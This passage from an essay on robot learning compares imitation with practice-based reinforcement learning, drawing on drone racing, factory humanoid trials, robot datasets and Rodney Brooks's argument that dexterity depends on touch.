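Without demonstrations, the policy never succeeded by chance, so it never received a reward and learned nothing. This result supports Patel's argument against Sutton that imitation gives a robot a starting point.

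Practice also helped with tasks that were not part of the training. In three such tasks, the robot had to find a bowl from a description of where it stood. Practice on other tasks improved the policy at all three, while further imitation on those other tasks made it fail completely at two. On real robot arms, which had contributed no training data, practice in the simulator raised average success on four tasks from 17.5% to 38.5%. Those four did not include the can task, so the pushcut has been shown only in simulation.

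Physical robots discovered their own moves earlier and with less human help. In Google's 2018 QT-Opt project, a group of robot arms practised picking objects out of bins. They made more than 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). A simple hand-written program collected the first attempts, and no person demonstrated how to grasp. The arms nevertheless learned to push crowded objects apart before grasping one, and to try again when an object slipped out.

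Picking objects from a bin is unusually easy for a robot to practice. Whatever it drops usually falls back into the bin, ready for the next attempt, and a camera can check whether the gripper is holding something. Folding a shirt is harder to practice because the robot or a person has to unfold the shirt before each new attempt.

### Faster than the champions

Drone racing provides much stronger evidence that robots can outperform people. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described in *Nature* a racing drone called Swift, which trained by reinforcement learning without copying any pilot. It earned reward for getting closer to the next gate and for keeping that gate in its camera's view. It practiced nearly entirely in a simulator, where it could go through 100 million steps in about an hour.

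To make the simulator more realistic, the team flew the drone around the real course for less than a minute and measured how its movements and position estimates differed from those in the simulator. They added these differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. Swift then raced three human champions who had practised on the course for a week. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second faster than the best human.

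Part of this lead came from hardware. Swift had a motion sensor on board, while the pilots saw only the video from their drones. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, while an expert pilot takes about 220. Swift was less adaptable than the pilots, who could often keep flying after a crash. But it flew better lines through some turns, and it had not learned them from recordings of pilots. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi, using a single forward-facing camera.

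In 2024, Google DeepMind used a similar combination of simulation and real play to train a table tennis robot. The robot learned in simulation and then played against people. The team added the balls from those games to the simulation and trained the robot again. It beat all the beginners it faced and just over half of the intermediate players, but none of the advanced ones.

Drone flight is well suited to simulation because a drone touches almost nothing but air. If the simulator's motors are 1% too strong, the simulated drone accelerates about 1% too fast, and the real one can correct the difference a moment later. When a robot reaches for a cup, a one-millimetre error may determine whether a finger presses against the rim or misses it, which leads to very different outcomes. Champion-level drone flight is therefore weak evidence that the same method would produce a robot that cooks equally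 well.

### What the leading robots learned from

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind released its latest robot model, which Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The tests covered more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the earlier baseline's, depending on the kind of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

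The company also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. They succeeded 96% of the time.

That is impressive for a humanoid in a working factory, but 凤凰网 notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials, how long the work took or how fast the line ran. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. With 480 successes in 500 trials, it would almost certainly be above 93%. It also matters what counted as a trial, because if the figure applies to single parts, the robot would fill a container of ten parts without a mistake only about two thirds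 of the time.

The model's predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, came out in July 2026 and did much worse at tasks that use the fingers. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, an Apollo robot picked things up from a table 68.4% of the time and from the floor 45.7%. With more elaborate hands, it tied a rubbish bag in 44% of trials and completed a dustpan task in 32%. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* called the robots slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

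These success rates don't measure how much the robots learned from practice. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025, learned to act mainly from data recorded on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot. People usually steer that robot by hand to record demonstrations. One version of Gemini Robotics 2 runs on the robot's own computer, and the company said a few hours of data were enough to adapt it to a new kind of robot, according to The Robot Report. This suggests that much of what such a model learns carries over from one body to another.

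The balance between practice and demonstrations is easier to estimate for Physical Intelligence's model. To practise folding and labelling cardboard boxes, RECAP used two rounds of 960 attempts each, which would total 320 hours if every attempt had lasted the full ten minutes. The model also learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so practice made up at most about 3% of the total. Yet it doubled the number of boxes finished per hour, probably because it focused on mistakes the model was actually making.

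Robot datasets have grown quickly. DROID, the public dataset that V-JEPA 2's robot data came from, has about 350 hours. In November 2025 the startup Generalist AI said it had collected 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation and was adding 10,000 a week. At 16 waking hours a day, 270,000 hours is about 46 years of a person's life. That is still far less than the human writing that language models learn from, and a robot has to learn about many kinds of bodies, objects and materials from it.

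### Why robots practise so little

A few hundred hours of practice can help a lot, but collecting far more is difficult, mainly because practice takes up people's time as well as the robots'. For RECAP, people judged the attempts, corrected mistakes and reset the scene each time. The judges scored several aspects of quality before deciding whether an attempt succeeded, because no simple sensor can detect a badly folded shirt. If setting up and judging a ten-minute attempt takes a person two minutes, the 1,920 attempts at box assembly would take 64 hours of work, on top of the time operators spent on corrections.

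Some mistakes also do damage. A robot that drops the coffee holder may dent it or spill hot coffee, whereas a simulated robot can make that mistake a million times without harm. Engineers therefore keep physical robots close to behaviour that already works. Amin and colleagues describe their robot's exploration as largely "greedy", meaning that it tries the actions it already rates highest, and variety comes from random differences between attempts and from human corrections. This is a sensible way to fold more shirts per hour but is poorly suited to finding methods that no person has thought of.

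Practice doesn't always bring steady progress. One robot assembled fewer boxes per hour after its first round of practice than before, and improved only after the second. A team with a smaller budget might have stopped after the first round and concluded that practice did not work.

Practice in simulation avoids most of these problems but adds others. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can make large robot policies more robust than imitation does, but is substantially more expensive because it generates new attempts during training. A simulated kitchen also needs cloth, liquids and cardboard that behave like the real things. In *SimpleVLA-RL*'s tests on real arms, practice in simulation raised the success rate for picking up a bottle from 0% to only 14%, probably because a slightly misplaced gripper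 knocks the bottle over.

### The sense that nobody recorded

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, thinks today's humanoids are learning from the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that they can't become dexterous by watching people, because dexterity depends on touch.

His argument starts from three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Each relied on earlier technology that had already extracted what people need, though each seemed to learn everything from raw data. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound make speech intelligible. Cameras and image formats preserve what a person needs to recognise a scene, and writing preserves language for distant readers. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record,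 transmit and replay touch, and there is no archive of touch like the vast archives of speech, images and text.

Such an archive would have to hold a lot of information. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes two videos from the lab of Roland Johansson, a Swedish touch researcher. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

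Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoids on video of people at work, which doesn't record what those people feel through touch. Steering a robot by remote control doesn't fill this gap, because the operator feels little of what the robot touches. Rodney Brooks concluded that humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years from profitable use. He has a financial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes for investors with the makers of humanoids.

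Robots have since done more without touch than Brooks's argument might suggest. The arms that Amin and colleagues trained sense only their joint and gripper positions and the images from three cameras, yet they can press down ground coffee and lock its holder into place. Brooks accepts that folding towels needs little touch, but making espresso takes force and precision. The woman in the video also eventually lit her match, although she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and in her muscles.

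A robot can sometimes infer a force without a touch sensor. Many motors behave like a spring between the position the computer asks for and the position the arm reaches:

$$F=k\,(x_{\text{asked}}-x_{\text{reached}})$$

If the stiffness $k$ is 500 newtons per metre and a cup stops the hand one centimetre short of its commanded position, the hand is pressing with 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water. A robot that keeps track of its own commands can learn to estimate force from this gap. But friction in the joints makes the estimate less precise, and one number for a whole arm can't show which edge of a match is slipping.

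The results for Gemini Robotics 2 fit Brooks's view in one respect. The robot succeeded in 92% of trials at unscrewing a light bulb but in only 36% at screwing one in. A person screwing in a bulb finds the start of the thread largely by feel. The need for touch is only one possible explanation, since lining up the bulb is also harder to do by sight. The factory pilot doesn't settle the question either, because picking up metal brackets is much easier than lighting a match, and the pilot is a proof of concept, not yet a profitable product.

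If nobody has recorded touch on a large scale, as Brooks argues, then robots with good touch sensors will have to gather much of that data themselves, though he does not draw this conclusion. He describes one alternative from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove with a robot hand attached, and the robot hand copies the person's finger movements while its sensors record touch. This captures human demonstrations one hand at a time, whereas every robot with sensors in its fingers could record touch whenever it worked.

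He also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. Most policies turn current sensor readings directly into the next movement. Johansson found that people look at an object, judge what it is made of and predict the force they will need. When the prediction is wrong, they adjust quickly. That is a small world model of touch, much like the one a simulated hand formed when it learned to predict its own sensations.

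### World models from a robot's own data

A robot can get better at a task without a model of what each action will cause. In RECAP, the network that estimates the remaining time predicts how an attempt will turn out, but it doesn't take a proposed movement as an input, so it can't compare two pushes before the robot makes either of them.

Success at a task is also weak evidence of a world model, because a robot can succeed by relying on regularities in its demonstrations. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that close the gripper on nothing and then lift anyway. In successful demonstrations, a closed gripper almost always holds something, so a policy can predict the lift from the closing alone. A robot that does this isn't using any representation of whether it holds an object. More demonstrations of the same kind can raise the success rate without removing this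 habit.

Other systems do learn the effects of actions from data that contains no human skill. The pushing policy in *Unifying Policy Learning and State Prediction through Spatial Language Modeling* (2026) learned to predict the next action and how the scene would change. Training it first on random interactions, and then on actions and scene changes together, worked better than training it on demonstrated actions alone. A clear physical example is the video predictor that Finn, Goodfellow and Levine trained on robot arms' own pushes in bins of objects.

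Physical robots have certainly provided the data for world models without copying people. A stricter question is whether people could have supplied the same data. For these pushes they probably could have, by moving the same arms in the same bins with a joystick.

In two other cases, a robot's own experience corrected an inaccurate model. Amigo and colleagues' humanoid corrected its world model, and Swift's experience corrected the simulator in which it trained. Both robots supplied facts that the earlier data or equations had not settled, and in that sense they went beyond imitation. But each robot's facts concerned only that machine and its surroundings, and people could have measured them with the right instruments. Because Swift's corrections went into the simulator, its success also doesn't prove that the network it raced with could predict the drone's motion.

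Human data may fall short most clearly in touch. A robot's fingertip has its own shape, stiffness and sensors, so no recording of a human hand contains the signals the fingertip will produce when a wet mug begins to slip. People can supply those signals only by using the robot's own hand or a copy of it.

Schut and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero had formed concepts that people lack, but none of these experiments did the same for a physical robot. Researchers could compare a robot's network before and after practice, looking for a pattern of activity that predicts, for example, when a shirt is about to slip. They would check whether known properties such as weight, stiffness and friction can account for the pattern, then change it and see whether the robot changes its grip. If it did, they could try to teach the pattern to human operators, as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's puzzles,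 and see whether the operators drop fewer shirts.
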